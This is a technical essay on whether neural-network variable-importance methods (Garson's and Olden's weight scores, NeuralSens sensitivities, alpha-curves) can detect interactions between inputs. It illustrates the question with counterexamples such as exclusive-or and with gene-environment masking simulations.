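The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for the connection weight method and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the others. Only the connection weight method consistently ranked all the variables correctly. The others identified either the first few important variables or none. Garson's algorithm performed worst, although ecologists used it most.

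The objection to field data was sound, and the result is a good reason to avoid Garson's algorithm. But the study's abstract mentions no interactions in the simulated data, and even a perfect ranking of single variables would not show whether two variables add their effects or change each other's. The figure of 0.92 therefore measures how well the method ranked variables under the simulated relationships, not how well it detects interactions.

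A signed sum suits data without interactions. A network can fit a linear relationship by keeping its hidden units on the nearly straight middle part of their curves, where the slopes are almost equal. Olden's scores are then roughly proportional to the true coefficients. Marcus Beck tested a version of Garson's algorithm that he had modified to keep the signs in *Variable importance in neural networks*, a 2013 post on his blog R is my friend. He simulated 10,000 observations of eight inputs and made the outcome a linear function of them plus noise. The scores closely matched the true coefficients. Beck suggested repeating the exercise with quadratic terms and interactions.

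Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, ran a test that did include an interaction. They simulated 500 observations of ten independent inputs, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Only five of the inputs affected the outcome:

y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

A network with eight hidden units explained 94 percent of the variance in observations held out of training (cross-validated R² = 0.94). Even so, Garson's algorithm ranked x₈, which has no effect, above x₅, and Olden's method ranked x₁₀, which also has no effect, above x₂.

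The second error, Olden's method misplacing x₂, is striking because x₂ has a large effect even after averaging over x₁. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the outcome by 6.4 on average, more than the 5 that x₅ can add, so some one-variable summaries can detect x₂ despite the interaction. The test used one network trained on one simulated dataset, so it does not establish how often such errors occur. It also does not establish whether the interaction caused this one, because the formula contains curvature as well.

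Greenwell and colleagues compared these methods with their own measure, the standard deviation of an input's partial dependence plot. It ranked the five real inputs first, and an extension for pairs singled out x₁ and x₂. Both measures would be zero for exclusive-or with balanced inputs, because the plots are flat and each input's effect stays the same size when the other input changes, even though its direction reverses.

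### A network whose inputs all score zero

A small network that computes exclusive-or shows how signed sums lose an interaction completely. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and these weights:

| | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −5 | −15 |
| x₁ | 10 | 10 |
| x₂ | 10 | 10 |
| Weight to the output | 10 | −10 |

The intercept of the output unit is −5. Hidden unit 1 switches on when at least one input is 1, and hidden unit 2 only when both are. The second unit then cancels the first. The network gives a probability of 0.992 when exactly one input is 1 and 0.007 otherwise.

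The Olden score of x₁ is 10 × 10 − 10 × 10 = 0, and x₂ has the same score. Yet changing either input always moves the probability from almost 0 to almost 1 or back, and the interaction contrast is −19.6 in log-odds. The activations of the two hidden units differ only because of their intercepts, which the method ignores. If both intercepts were −5, the units' contributions would cancel for every combination of inputs and the prediction would be constant, but both Olden scores would still be zero. Garson's algorithm gives each input 50 percent in both networks, so it cannot distinguish them either.

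A trained network will rarely cancel so exactly, but the weights of the infertility network lead to the same conclusion without any cancellation. For women aged 22 with a parity of 1, the contrast between the two kinds of abortion is 2.21 in log-odds, so they reinforce each other. Lowering the intercept of hidden unit 1 from 5.594 to 1.635 would start these women further down the S-shaped curve. Each kind of abortion alone would then take the unit most of the way to the bottom, leaving little for the other to add. The contrast would become −2.21, while every score in the earlier table would stay the same.

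The interaction depends on where the inputs place each hidden unit on its activation curve. Scores built from connection weights include neither the intercepts, which help determine that position, nor the slope of the curve there, so the interaction is lost before any averaging or plotting.

### Neural interpretation diagrams and the opposite-sign rule

Some researchers look for interactions in a drawing of the weights. A neural interpretation diagram, which Özesmi and Özesmi introduced to ecology in 1999, shows the units as points and the connections as lines. The thickness of a line shows the size of the weight, and the shading shows its sign. Beck found these diagrams "quite useless for anything but the simplest models", particularly when the signs change after the hidden layer.

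Kingston and colleagues state that two inputs interact if their weights into the same hidden unit have opposite signs. The infertility network is a counterexample. Both kinds of abortion have negative weights into both hidden units, so by this rule they do not interact, despite the contrast of 2.21.

Two inputs with nonzero weights interact in a hidden unit almost everywhere, whatever the signs of the weights. For a unit with output σ(z), the mixed second derivative with respect to the two inputs is σ″(z)w₁w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are their weights and σ″ is the rate at which the slope of the unit's curve changes. This rate is positive on the lower half of the curve, negative on the upper half and zero only at the midpoint. The signs of the weights help determine whether the inputs strengthen or weaken each other's effects.

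Pak's *Interaction Between Variables* illustrates this with the function tanh(x₁ + 2x₂), where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Both weights are positive. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 0.96 to the output when x₁ is 0, but only 0.23 when x₁ is 1, because the unit is then already closer to saturation, where the curve flattens.

Exclusive-or shows that the rule can give two answers for the same function. In the network above, all the weights into the hidden units are positive, so the rule indicates no interaction. Another network could use one hidden unit that switches on when only x₁ is 1, with weights of 10 and −10, and a second that switches on when only x₂ is 1, with weights of −10 and 10. If all its intercepts are −5 and its output weights are 10, its predictions differ from those of the first network by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For this second network, the rule indicates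 an interaction, and Olden's scores are still zero.

Opposite signs do not prove an interaction either. If one hidden unit computes σ(x₁ − x₂) and another computes σ(x₂ − x₁), their outputs always add up to 1, so the prediction is constant when their output weights are equal. A method that examines each hidden unit separately misses this cancellation. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) also starts from the weights entering each hidden unit, but it scores pairs of inputs by the size of those weights and adapts Garson's algorithm to measure each unit's influence on the output.

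### Testing the scores against shuffled data

Training starts from random weights, so an input can get a large score by chance. In 2002 Olden and Jackson proposed a randomisation test to deal with this. In the variant that Kingston and colleagues used, the analyst trains a network and records each input's signed sum. The analyst then shuffles the outcomes among the observations, which destroys any relationship with the inputs, and trains again. After many repetitions, an input counts as significant if its original score exceeds 95 percent of its scores on shuffled data. The analyst removes the other inputs and repeats the procedure. A similar test decides which hidden units to keep.

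They tried it on a simulated series in which each value depended on three earlier ones:

xₜ = 0.3xₜ₋₁ − 0.6xₜ₋₄ − 0.5xₜ₋₉ + noise

The first network had the 15 preceding values as inputs and five hidden units. The procedure eventually kept the three correct inputs and removed all the hidden units with either of two training algorithms, leaving the right structure for a linear relationship. The final scores with the more successful algorithm were 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56. These are ordinary regression coefficients because the network has no hidden units, so they can be read as effects.

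An intermediate network, with 15 inputs and two hidden units, gave very different scores. The largest, about 3.5 each, were for the values 12 and 13 steps back, which have no direct effect. Among the inputs that do have a direct effect, the largest score in magnitude was −1.34. Yet the network's error was 0.542, against 0.544 for the final network, and the outputs of the two almost coincided on a plot.

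Kingston and colleagues concluded that the intermediate network had learned the wrong relationship and that its error did not show this. The importance scores may have been wrong instead. If two networks give nearly the same outputs, an input is unlikely to have a dominant effect in one and none in the other, although correlations between successive values of the series could explain part of the difference. Large weights into a hidden unit whose output barely changes would give inputs high scores even if they had little effect on the network's output.

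The randomisation test partly protects against this. With age in raw years, many networks trained on shuffled outcomes would also have a saturated unit and a large score for age, so the infertility network's score of 8.3 might not look unusual.

The test does not help with interactions, because shuffling gives the score a baseline without changing what it measures. In the exclusive-or network, both inputs have scores of zero, which cannot stand out from the scores on shuffled data, so the test would remove the only two inputs that matter. An input that passes may have an additive effect, take part in an interaction, or both.

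Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, instead randomise each input in turn and measure its contribution to the network's predictive ability. Saturated units do not distort this measure, since large weights do not matter if they leave the predictions unchanged. The method would also show that both inputs of exclusive-or are important, because randomising either one makes the predictions useless. But it gives each input a single number, which does not show that the input's effect reverses depending on the value of the other.

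## Summaries of sensitivities over a whole dataset: NeuralSens and α-curves

Scores built from connection weights don't account for where each observation places the hidden units on their activation curves. The partial derivatives method does, because it calculates the output's sensitivity to every input at every observation. Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek used such sensitivities in 1995 to choose networks that would predict new data well. With three inputs and 2,000 observations, the method produces 6,000 numbers, so the analyst has to summarise them, and the choice of summary determines whether an interaction is still visible.

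### Three numbers for each input

NeuralSens, an R package by Pizarroso and colleagues, calculates the sensitivities with the chain rule. For the sensitivities s₁ to sₙ to one input at n observations, it reports the mean, the standard deviation and the root mean square, √((s₁² + … + sₙ²)/n). The root mean square serves as the importance score because positive and negative sensitivities do not cancel in it. It is zero only if the sensitivity is zero at every observation. Apart from a small correction for sample size, its square is the sum of the squares of the mean and standard deviation, so it adds no information to those two numbers.

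The main example uses simulated data with three independent inputs, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

Y = X₁² − 0.5X₂ + noise

X₃ has no effect. A network with ten hidden units gave these results:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | −0.005 | 1.945 | 1.945 |
| X₂ | −0.486 | 0.067 | 0.490 |
| X₃ | −0.003 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

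The true sensitivities are 2X₁, −0.5 and 0, so a perfect network's sensitivities would have standard deviations of about 2, 0 and 0. This network's standard deviations are close to those values.

Pizarroso and colleagues derive three rules from such tables. If the mean and the standard deviation are both near zero, the input has no effect. If only the standard deviation is near zero, the effect is linear. If the standard deviation is not near zero, the effect is nonlinear, whatever the mean. They add that it is hard to say how small a standard deviation must be to count as zero. The package has since gained tests based on random resampling, which Portela González, Muñoz San Roque and Pizarroso Gonzalo document in its current manual, *Sensitivity Analysis of Neural Networks*. These tests can help to decide whether a sensitivity varies, but they don't explain the variation.

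### Fifty networks of each size

The case for using sensitivities instead of Garson's and Olden's scores is that sensitivities depend only on the function the network computes, while the scores also depend on which of many possible sets of weights computes it. In the infertility network, age's Olden score could change sign while every prediction stayed the same. The sensitivities would also stay the same, because they are derivatives of the predictions.

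Pizarroso and colleagues tested this stability on the simulated data. They trained 50 networks with 1 hidden unit, 50 with 10 and 50 with 20, each from different random starting weights. When the networks had enough hidden units to predict Y well, the three measures hardly differed from one network to the next. One hidden unit is too few because its S-shaped curve can only rise or only fall as X₁ increases, whereas X₁² falls and then rises.

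They go too far in concluding that the derivatives will be the same in any network that predicts precisely enough. Two networks can agree closely in their predictions and still differ in their sensitivities, particularly where there are few observations. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(100x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01, but changes its slope by up to 1. The test used a smooth function with plenty of data, which makes such differences unlikely. The function also had no interactions, so the stable results are no evidence that the measures can detect them.

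The choice of method may matter little in easy cases. For example, in a network that identifies iris species from petal and sepal size, the mean sensitivities for one species resembled Olden's scores, and the root mean square sensitivities resembled Garson's.

### Temperature and electricity demand in Madrid

The third rule, that a varying sensitivity means a nonlinear effect, is close to the usual rule for generalised weights. Pizarroso and colleagues justify it by saying that the effect changes with the value of the input. In his doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques Based on Partial Derivatives*, Pizarroso Gonzalo (2023) derives the rule from two examples, a straight line and the sum of a linear and a squared term. Both are additive. The rule is correct for additive functions, because in them an input's sensitivity can change only with the input itself.

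Electricity demand in Madrid is a harder case. The data are daily, from July 2007 to November 2012, and the network has two inputs: the mean temperature and an index of how much the day of the week and holidays reduce demand. Pizarroso and colleagues plotted the sensitivities over two years. The sensitivity to temperature is positive in summer, because hotter days mean more air conditioning, and negative in winter, because warmer days mean less heating. They describe this as a seasonal effect of temperature.

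Demand is high on cold days and on hot days and lower in between, so a U-shaped curve in temperature alone is enough to reverse the sign of temperature's effect between seasons, and "nonlinear" is a good description here. The reversal sounds like an interaction between temperature and season, but the network receives no date, so season cannot interact with anything in it.

The same plot shows a sign of a real interaction, because the sensitivity to the working-day index varies more in winter than in summer. Temperature is the only other input, so it probably changes the effect of the index, unless the index itself takes different values in winter. If temperature does change the effect of the index, the index also changes the effect of temperature, because the mixed second derivative is the same in either order. The standard deviation for temperature would then combine a large amount of curvature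 with some interaction, and a reader could not separate the two from that number alone.

### Two functions with identical sensitivities

For some functions, no summary of the sensitivities can separate the two. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compare their product with half the sum of their squares:

| | x₁x₂ | (x₁² + x₂²)/2 |
|---|---|---|
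| Sensitivity to x₁ | x₂ | x₁ |
| Sensitivity to x₂ | x₁ | x₂ |
| Mean of each sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of each | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed second derivative | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction contrast, from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The product has only interaction and the sum of squares has only curvature, yet all four sensitivities have the same normal distribution. Any summary calculated from one input's sensitivities, such as the mean, standard deviation, root mean square or histogram, is therefore the same for all four. Under the third rule, all four effects count as nonlinear. This is misleading for the product, because its output is linear in x₁ when x₂ is fixed.

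Plotting the sensitivities to the two inputs against each other does not help either. In both functions they are independent normal variables, so the scatter plot would show the same round cloud. The derivatives do distinguish the functions at individual points. At (1, 2), for example, the sensitivity to x₁ is 2 for the product and 1 for the sum of squares. This information is lost when the analyst discards the points at which the sensitivities were taken.

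Engineers have known about this problem for decades. In 1991 Morris proposed a method for finding the important inputs of slow computer simulations. It changes one input by a fixed step at several random points and summarises the changes in output by their mean and standard deviation. According to *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019), Morris himself mentioned that the method cannot separate nonlinearity from interaction. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) adds that the method cannot identify which inputs interact. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) accordingly puts inputs with nonlinear effects, interactions or both in one group.

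The ambiguity can also cause a nonlinear effect to be mistaken for an interaction. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) treats a high mean together with a high variance as a sign of interaction, whereas the NeuralSens rule would indicate a nonlinear effect. The function 5(x₁ + 1)² is a counterexample to the interaction reading, because its sensitivity, 10x₁ + 10, has a mean and a standard deviation of 10 even though there is no second input for x₁ to interact with.

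### α-curves

Averages can also hide an input that matters only in a small region. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, replace the single importance score with a curve. For each number α from 1 upwards, they calculate

M(α) = ((|s₁|^α + … + |sₙ|^α)/n)^(1/α)

At α = 1 this is the average absolute sensitivity, and at α = 2 it is the root mean square. As α grows, the largest sensitivities count for more, and at infinity only the largest one counts. The usual plot shows the value for α from 1 to 16 and then at infinity, and the curve never falls as α increases.

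The formula is derived from how much the output can change when the analyst nudges one input at every observation. This depends on how the nudges and the output changes are measured. If every nudge has the same maximum size and the output changes are added up, the result is proportional to the average absolute sensitivity. If the total amount of nudging is fixed instead, the output changes most when all of it goes to the most sensitive observation, and the result is the maximum absolute sensitivity. Other choices give the values of α in between.

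The example that shows the benefit has 50,000 simulated observations of independent normal inputs, several of them irrelevant:

Y = X₁² + 2X₂ + ∛X₃/10

The sensitivity to X₃ is 1/(30|X₃|^(2/3)). It is 0.03 when X₃ is 1, but 3.3 when X₃ is 0.001, and it grows without limit as X₃ approaches zero. Its average is about 0.08, compared with 2 for X₂, so the ordinary measures make X₃ look almost irrelevant. SHAP, a popular method that divides each prediction among the inputs, does too. The α-curve of X₃ starts low, rises rapidly once α passes 4 and ends far above that of X₂.

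The curve correctly shows that the output is very sensitive to X₃ somewhere. Pizarroso Gonzalo infers that X₃ should stay in the model, but a steep slope over a tiny interval has little effect on the output. Raising X₃ from −0.001 to 0.001 adds 0.02 to the output, and X₃ accounts for about 0.1 percent of the output's variance. The height of the curve also depends partly on the sample. For α of 1.5 or more, M(α) for X₃ keeps growing as the dataset grows, because more observations fall very close to zero. Pizarroso and colleagues warn that extreme derivatives can distort the curve at high α.

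California house prices provide a better example of the method's value. In a network that predicts the median price of a neighbourhood, latitude has a lower average sensitivity than longitude but the highest maximum sensitivity of all the inputs. Pizarroso and colleagues suggest that in some places a small move north or south may change the predicted price a lot, perhaps between the first and second rows of houses from the beach. An analyst who looked only at averages could miss this.

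Pizarroso and colleagues' map of the prices also suggests an interaction. Prices fall with distance from the shore, and California's coast runs diagonally, so the effect of moving north depends on longitude. But the curve for latitude would rise in the same way if the price's sensitivity to latitude varied only with latitude. They acknowledge that a rising curve can come from a nonlinear effect or from an interaction, that the method does not distinguish the two, and that other methods may be necessary to do so.

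The product and the sum of squares confirm this. Their sensitivities have the same distribution, so their α-curves are the same, rising from 0.80 at α = 1 to 1 at α = 2 and 1.32 at α = 4. Pizarroso Gonzalo's thesis includes a similar test with networks trained to predict (X₁ + 2)(X₂ + 2) plus noise, where both inputs were uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The two inputs had almost identical α-curves, and of the measures he tried, only the second derivatives showed the interaction.

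A flat α-curve can also mislead. According to Pizarroso and colleagues, the curve is flat if and only if the output is a constant multiple of the input plus a function of the other inputs, which would rule out an interaction. Exclusive-or is a counterexample. Its sensitivities at the four corners are all 1 or −1, so both curves are flat despite the interaction. The older measures do better here, because a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at least show that the effect varies.

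### Splitting the variance

The repair is to keep each sensitivity together with the value of its own input. Suppose an analyst sorts the observations into groups with the same value of x₁. Any spread in the sensitivity to x₁ within a group must come from the other inputs, and is therefore a sign of interaction. A standard identity in statistics splits the variance of a sensitivity s₁ in this way:

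Var(s₁) = Var(E[s₁ | x₁]) + E[Var(s₁ | x₁)]

The first term is the variance of the group averages, and the second is the average variance within the groups. If the inputs are independent, the first measures curvature in the average effect of x₁, and the second measures interaction. For the functions discussed so far, the split gives:

| Function | Sensitivity to x₁ | Variance | Curvature | Interaction |
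|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (x₁² + x₂²)/2 | x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or, four equally common cases | 1 − 2x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (x₁ + 2)(x₂ + 2) + x₁² | 2x₁ + x₂ + 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

The last function is the second one in Pizarroso Gonzalo's test, with inputs between −1 and 1. Its first-derivative measures showed a stronger nonlinear effect for X₁ than for X₂, which he attributed to the squared term. The split supports this, since 80 percent of the variance in the sensitivity to X₁ comes from curvature. The other 20 percent comes from interaction, which the first-derivative measures could not show. The sensitivity to X₂ is x₁ + 2, so all of its variance comes from interaction.

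Similar ideas already exist as plots. For each observation, *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) varies one input over its range, holds the others fixed, and plots the derivative as a curve. Without interactions, all the curves coincide. A second panel shows their standard deviation at each value of the input. Averaging the square of this standard deviation over the input's distribution gives the interaction term in the split.

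The same check works on the predictions. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends plotting one line per patient and reading parallel lines as a sign of an additive effect, and diverging or crossing lines as a sign of an interaction. It also warns that the lines become unreadable with too many patients.

The NeuralSens article contains such a plot for a network that predicts air pollution in the suburbs of Boston from three inputs. Pizarroso and colleagues note that the lines differ in shape between observations, so showing only their average would mislead. Different shapes mean that the inputs interact. From the sensitivities, however, they conclude only that one input has an approximately linear effect and the other two have nonlinear effects.

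In real data, few observations have the same value of a continuous input, so the analyst has to group similar values. *RHALE* (2023) describes a plot that shows the average effect in each group and the standard deviation around it. If a group is too wide, curvature inside it looks like interaction. If it is too narrow, it has too few observations to estimate the spread. RHALE therefore adapts the widths to the data. In an example with 60 observations, it used six groups where the effect changed quickly and one where it was constant.

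Correlated inputs are a more serious problem. The sensitivity of the product x₁x₂ to x₁ is x₂, and if the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, x₁ largely predicts x₂. The split then assigns 81 percent of the variance in this sensitivity to curvature, although the product is linear in x₁. This is partly a limit of the data, because when x₂ nearly equals x₁, the product is nearly a square. Changing one input while holding the others fixed avoids the problem, but it relies on the network's predictions for combinations of inputs that may never occur.

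A small interaction term should also be interpreted cautiously, because a trained network never matches the true function exactly. In the first simulated example, the sensitivity to X₂ had a standard deviation of 0.067, although the true value was zero. Some of that variance could appear as interaction even when the data contain none.

### Colouring the points

NeuralSens restores the input values more simply, in one of its plots, which shows every sensitivity as a point coloured by the value of the input concerned. Pizarroso and colleagues use this plot to see whether an effect stays constant within a range of input values, but it can also separate curvature from interaction. The plots for the sum of squares and the product would have the same outline and differ only in their colours. For the sum of squares, the colours would run from low to high, because the sensitivity to x₁ is x₁, whereas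 for the product they would be mixed, because the sensitivity to x₁ does not depend on x₁.

In the Madrid network, the points for temperature are negative on cold days and positive on warm ones, as expected from a U-shaped curve. The points for the working-day index are higher at weekends, when the index is low, so some of their spread also comes from curvature. Colouring these points by temperature instead would show whether temperature explains the larger spread in winter.

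Mixed colours show that some other input matters, but not which one. With many inputs, the analyst would have to colour by each one in turn, and even this can fail. In three-input exclusive-or, the sensitivity to the first input is 1 or −1 depending on whether the other two are equal. Colouring by either of them alone would give an even mixture of colours at both 1 and −1. The variance split would still assign all the variance to interaction, without identifying the inputs that cause it.

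## Gene and environment: when one factor switches another off

Colouring the sensitivities by a second input is easiest when that input has only a few values, as a gene variant does. People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent, so researchers usually code a genotype as 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies of the variant a person carries. Geneticists call it masking when a variant switches off the effect of an environmental factor. The sensitivity to that factor is then zero for some genotypes and not for others. Frauke Günther, who also trained the infertility network, worked with two groups of colleagues to test whether networks can learn such patterns. They used simulated data, so they knew every person's true risk.

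### Two genes

Günther, Wawro and Bammann (2009), in *Neural networks for modeling gene-gene interactions in association studies*, simulated populations of a million people in which 1 percent had a disease. From each population they drew 100 samples, each with 1,000 patients and 1,000 healthy people. The risk depended on two genes according to one of six rules, each with a low-risk and a high-risk version. The additive rule adds a term for each gene, and the multiplicative rule multiplies the terms. A heterogeneity rule gave almost the same results as the additive one. Under the three epistatic rules, named for epistasis, or interaction between genes, the risk changes only if a person has enough copies of the variant in both genes.

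For each sample they trained networks with zero to five hidden units and kept the one with the best balance between fit and number of weights. They chose among logistic regressions with and without interaction terms in the same way. One set of regressions used the number of copies as the input. The other used two yes-or-no indicators per gene, one for having a single copy and one for having two. The table shows the average absolute errors in the predicted risk, added up over the nine combinations of genotypes, for the high-risk versions:

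| Rule | Network | Regression, copies | Regression, indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.206 | 0.254 | 0.280 |
| Multiplicative | 0.218 | 0.489 | 0.183 |
| Epistatic, two copies of each | 0.141 | 0.615 | 0.276 |
| Epistatic, at least one copy of each | 0.252 | 0.653 | 0.265 |
| Epistatic, two of one and at least one of the other | 0.156 | 0.866 | 0.233 |

Regression with indicators performed best under the multiplicative rule. Logistic regression adds effects in log-odds, which multiplies the odds. For a rare disease, this is almost the same as multiplying the risks, so the rule matches the model's structure. Regression with indicators also performed best, though narrowly, in the low-risk version of the second epistatic rule (0.307 versus 0.310).

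A regression with all the indicators and their products has nine coefficients, enough to fit any nine risks, so the network's better results elsewhere do not mean that it can represent more patterns. A network with a single hidden unit has only five weights, so it is less able to fit noise.

The regressions' interaction terms were a poor guide to the underlying rule. In the high-risk versions, the selected regression with indicators included interaction terms in 93 of 100 samples under the additive rule, but in only 12 of 100 under the multiplicative rule. Günther and colleagues regard the first rule as biological independence and the second as biological interaction, so by their standard the selected regression was usually wrong under both. But Günther and colleagues had no easy way to tell from a network whether an interaction was present, either.

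### One gene and one environmental factor

Günther, Pigeot and Bammann (2012), in *Artificial neural networks modeling gene-environment interaction*, replaced one gene with an environmental factor u, spread evenly between 0 and 100. They simulated populations of five million people, of whom 10 percent had the disease. In each population, 49 percent of people had no copies of the variant, 42 percent had one and 9 percent had two. They used eight risk models, each with a high-risk and a low-risk version. For each version, they drew 100 samples at each of three sizes (2,000, 1,000 and 400 people), and half the people in each sample were patients.

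Four of the models come from earlier work by Amato and colleagues. The other four involve masking. In masking model 1, the risk for people with no copies is

F(0, u) = c + (z − c) × σ(r(u − 50))

In the high-risk version c is 0.05, z is 0.254 and r is 0.15, so the risk rises along an S-shaped curve from 5 to about 25 percent. Everyone else's risk is 5 percent, whatever the value of u. In masking model 3, the environment raises the risk from 7.5 to 63 percent for people with two copies, while everyone else's stays at 7.5 percent. Models 2 and 4 are similar to models 1 and 3, but the gene also has an effect of its own.

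The errors below are for the high-risk versions and samples of 2,000. They are sums over 1,001 values of u for each of the three genotypes:

| Risk model | Network | Regression, copies | Regression, indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene only | 40.8 | 31.3 | 48.2 |
| Environment only | 46.1 | 277.1 | 277.1 |
| Additive | 45.1 | 256.5 | 260.1 |
| Interaction | 119.8 | 345.8 | 247.9 |
| Masking 1 | 38.6 | 211.6 | 105.8 |
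| Masking 2 | 117.9 | 359.1 | 155.4 |
| Masking 3 | 40.7 | 253.0 | 85.5 |
| Masking 4 | 103.4 | 228.1 | 85.2 |

For masking model 1, the network's average error is 1.3 percentage points, against 7.0 and 3.5 for the two regressions. In a regression on the number of copies, the slope of the log-odds changes by the same amount from each genotype to the next, so it cannot be steep for genotype 0 and flat for both 1 and 2. A regression with indicators allows a separate slope for each genotype, but the log-odds still follow a straight line within each genotype, so it misses the S-shape.

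The relative gap is largest in the environment-only model, where the network's error is a sixth of the regressions' even though there is no gene effect for the environment to interact with. The regressions had no curved terms for u, so the comparison measures how well each method handles curvature as well as interaction. A regression with a flexible curve for each genotype would have been a stronger competitor. *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores* (2025) found that nonlinear networks predicted slightly better than linear ones even when every simulated genetic effect was additive, because several measured variants jointly stood in for others, so better prediction by a network does not prove that there is an interaction.

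Regression also had a smaller error than the networks in several cases. With indicators, it did better on masking model 4 at every sample size, which Günther and colleagues could not explain. It also did better on masking model 2 in the samples of 400, and on the gene-only model in all the high-risk comparisons. When they repeated the study with a rarer variant (5 percent of gene copies instead of 30), regression did better on masking models 3 and 4. Only one person in 400 then has two copies, so a sample may contain almost nobody whose risk responds to the environment. Most of the networks they selected in this situation had no hidden units and could not represent masking.

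Larger samples help with weak effects. *Deep learning captures the effect of epistasis in multifactorial diseases* (2025) simulated cohorts of 20,000 and 100,000 people. Networks clearly outperformed linear models once epistasis contributed about 30 percent of the effect.

### Sensitivities in the masking models

The study did not report sensitivities, but the risk formulas give their values for a network that had learned the true risks. In masking model 1, at u = 50, the risk for people with no copies is 15.2 percent and rises by 0.765 percentage points per unit of u. Dividing this slope by p(1 − p), where p is the risk, gives the generalised weight, which is 0.059 in log-odds per unit of u. The weight is zero for the other 51 percent of the population, so the population average is 0.029, which is not the correct weight for either group.

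In masking model 3, the slope at u = 50 is 0.091 for people with two copies, steeper than in model 1. But these people are only 9 percent of the population, so the average slope is about 0.008. An analyst who ranked inputs by average sensitivity could discard an environmental factor that raises some people's risk from 7.5 to 63 percent.

The average also depends on how researchers recruit people. A sample with equal numbers of patients and healthy people has a larger share of high-risk people than the population does. At u = 50, the people who respond to the environment would make up 60 percent of the sample in model 1 and 19 percent in model 3. The averages would then be 0.036 and 0.017, even though no individual slope has changed.

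The summaries from the previous case recover some of the missing information. At u = 50, the α-curve for model 3 starts below the curve for model 1 but ends above it, because model 3 has a lower average sensitivity and a higher maximum. The variance split recovers more. Over the whole range of u, interaction accounts for about 64 percent of the variance in the sensitivity to the environment in model 1 and about 95 percent in model 3. Since the models have only two inputs, this interaction must be with the gene.

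Averaging the effects separately for each genotype would show the masking. Scholbeck and colleagues recommend averaging within subgroups like these instead of over everyone. When the relevant subgroups are unknown, they use a decision tree to look for groups in which the effects are similar.

### Derivatives for a genotype coded 0, 1 or 2

A derivative with respect to the environment makes sense because u can take any value, but nobody has a genotype between two codes. This is not a problem in a logistic regression on the number of copies, because the log-odds change by the same amount for each copy, so their derivative equals the difference between adjacent genotypes. A network with hidden units interpolates between the codes with a curve whose shape the data do not determine.

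For example, this network with one hidden unit closely reproduces the risks of masking model 1 in a sample that is half patients:

log-odds = −0.75 + 1.86 × σ(0.14(u − 45) − 15g)

Here g is the genotype. For people with no copies, the derivative with respect to g and the actual effect of having one copy instead are:

| u | Derivative with respect to g | Change in log-odds from g = 0 to g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
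| 20 | −0.79 | −0.05 |
| 45 | −6.98 | −0.93 |
| 70 | −0.79 | −1.81 |
| 100 | −0.01 | −1.86 |

The derivative is almost zero at u = 100, where the gene has its largest effect, because the hidden unit is saturated. It is the same at u = 20 as at u = 70, although the effect at u = 70 is 33 times as large. Changing the weight from −15 to −30 would double the derivative at u = 45 but change the log-odds of real genotypes by less than 0.002, so the differences in the last column would stay practically the same.

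Using two inputs per gene does not solve the problem. Motsinger-Reif and Ritchie (2008), in *Neural networks for genetic epidemiology*, list several studies that code the three genotypes as (−1, −1), (0, 2) and (1, −1). Going from the first genotype to the second changes both inputs, so neither input's derivative describes the step. Yes-or-no indicators have the same problem, because going from one copy to two switches one indicator off and the other on.

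Taking the difference between predictions for two real genotypes avoids these problems. The usual procedure sets everyone's genotype first to a reference value and then to another value. Scholbeck and colleagues prefer to change each person's actual genotype to the reference value, so only one of the two predictions is for a hypothetical person.

For an interaction between a gene and a continuous factor, the analyst can combine a derivative with a difference. In *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, Norton, Wang and Ai take the derivative with respect to the continuous input, then find how much that derivative changes between the two values of a yes-or-no input. In masking model 1 at u = 50, the log-odds slope is 0.059 with no copies and zero with one copy, so the interaction is −0.059 per unit of u.

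### Different slopes without an interaction term

Günther and colleagues also applied their method to real data on 138 patients and 1,599 other people. The inputs were one gene variant, one continuous environmental factor and a yes-or-no confounder, whose influence they wanted to remove. Using their selection procedure, they arrived at a network with no hidden units. This is an ordinary logistic regression, so each input's generalised weight is the same for everyone and the model has no interaction in log-odds.

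Yet they report that the network learned a different risk slope for each genotype. The risk fell as the environmental factor increased, and it fell more slowly in people with one or two copies of the variant. Both descriptions are correct, because the slopes differ in probability. If the weight of the environmental factor were −0.03 in log-odds, the risk would fall by 0.38 percentage points per unit for someone at 15 percent and by 0.22 points for someone at 8 percent.

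More generally, if two inputs have weights β₁ and β₂ and there is no interaction term, the mixed second derivative of the probability is

β₁β₂ × p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

as the formulas in Norton and colleagues imply. If both inputs have an effect, it is zero only where p is exactly 0.5. *Non-significant p-values?* (2018) likewise explains that converting log-odds back into probabilities introduces an interaction whether or not the analyst specified one.

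The different slopes are therefore not evidence that the gene changes the environment's effect on the log-odds. The absence of hidden units is not strong evidence against such a change, because the selection procedure also tended to choose networks without hidden units in the simulations where masking was present but the variant was rare.

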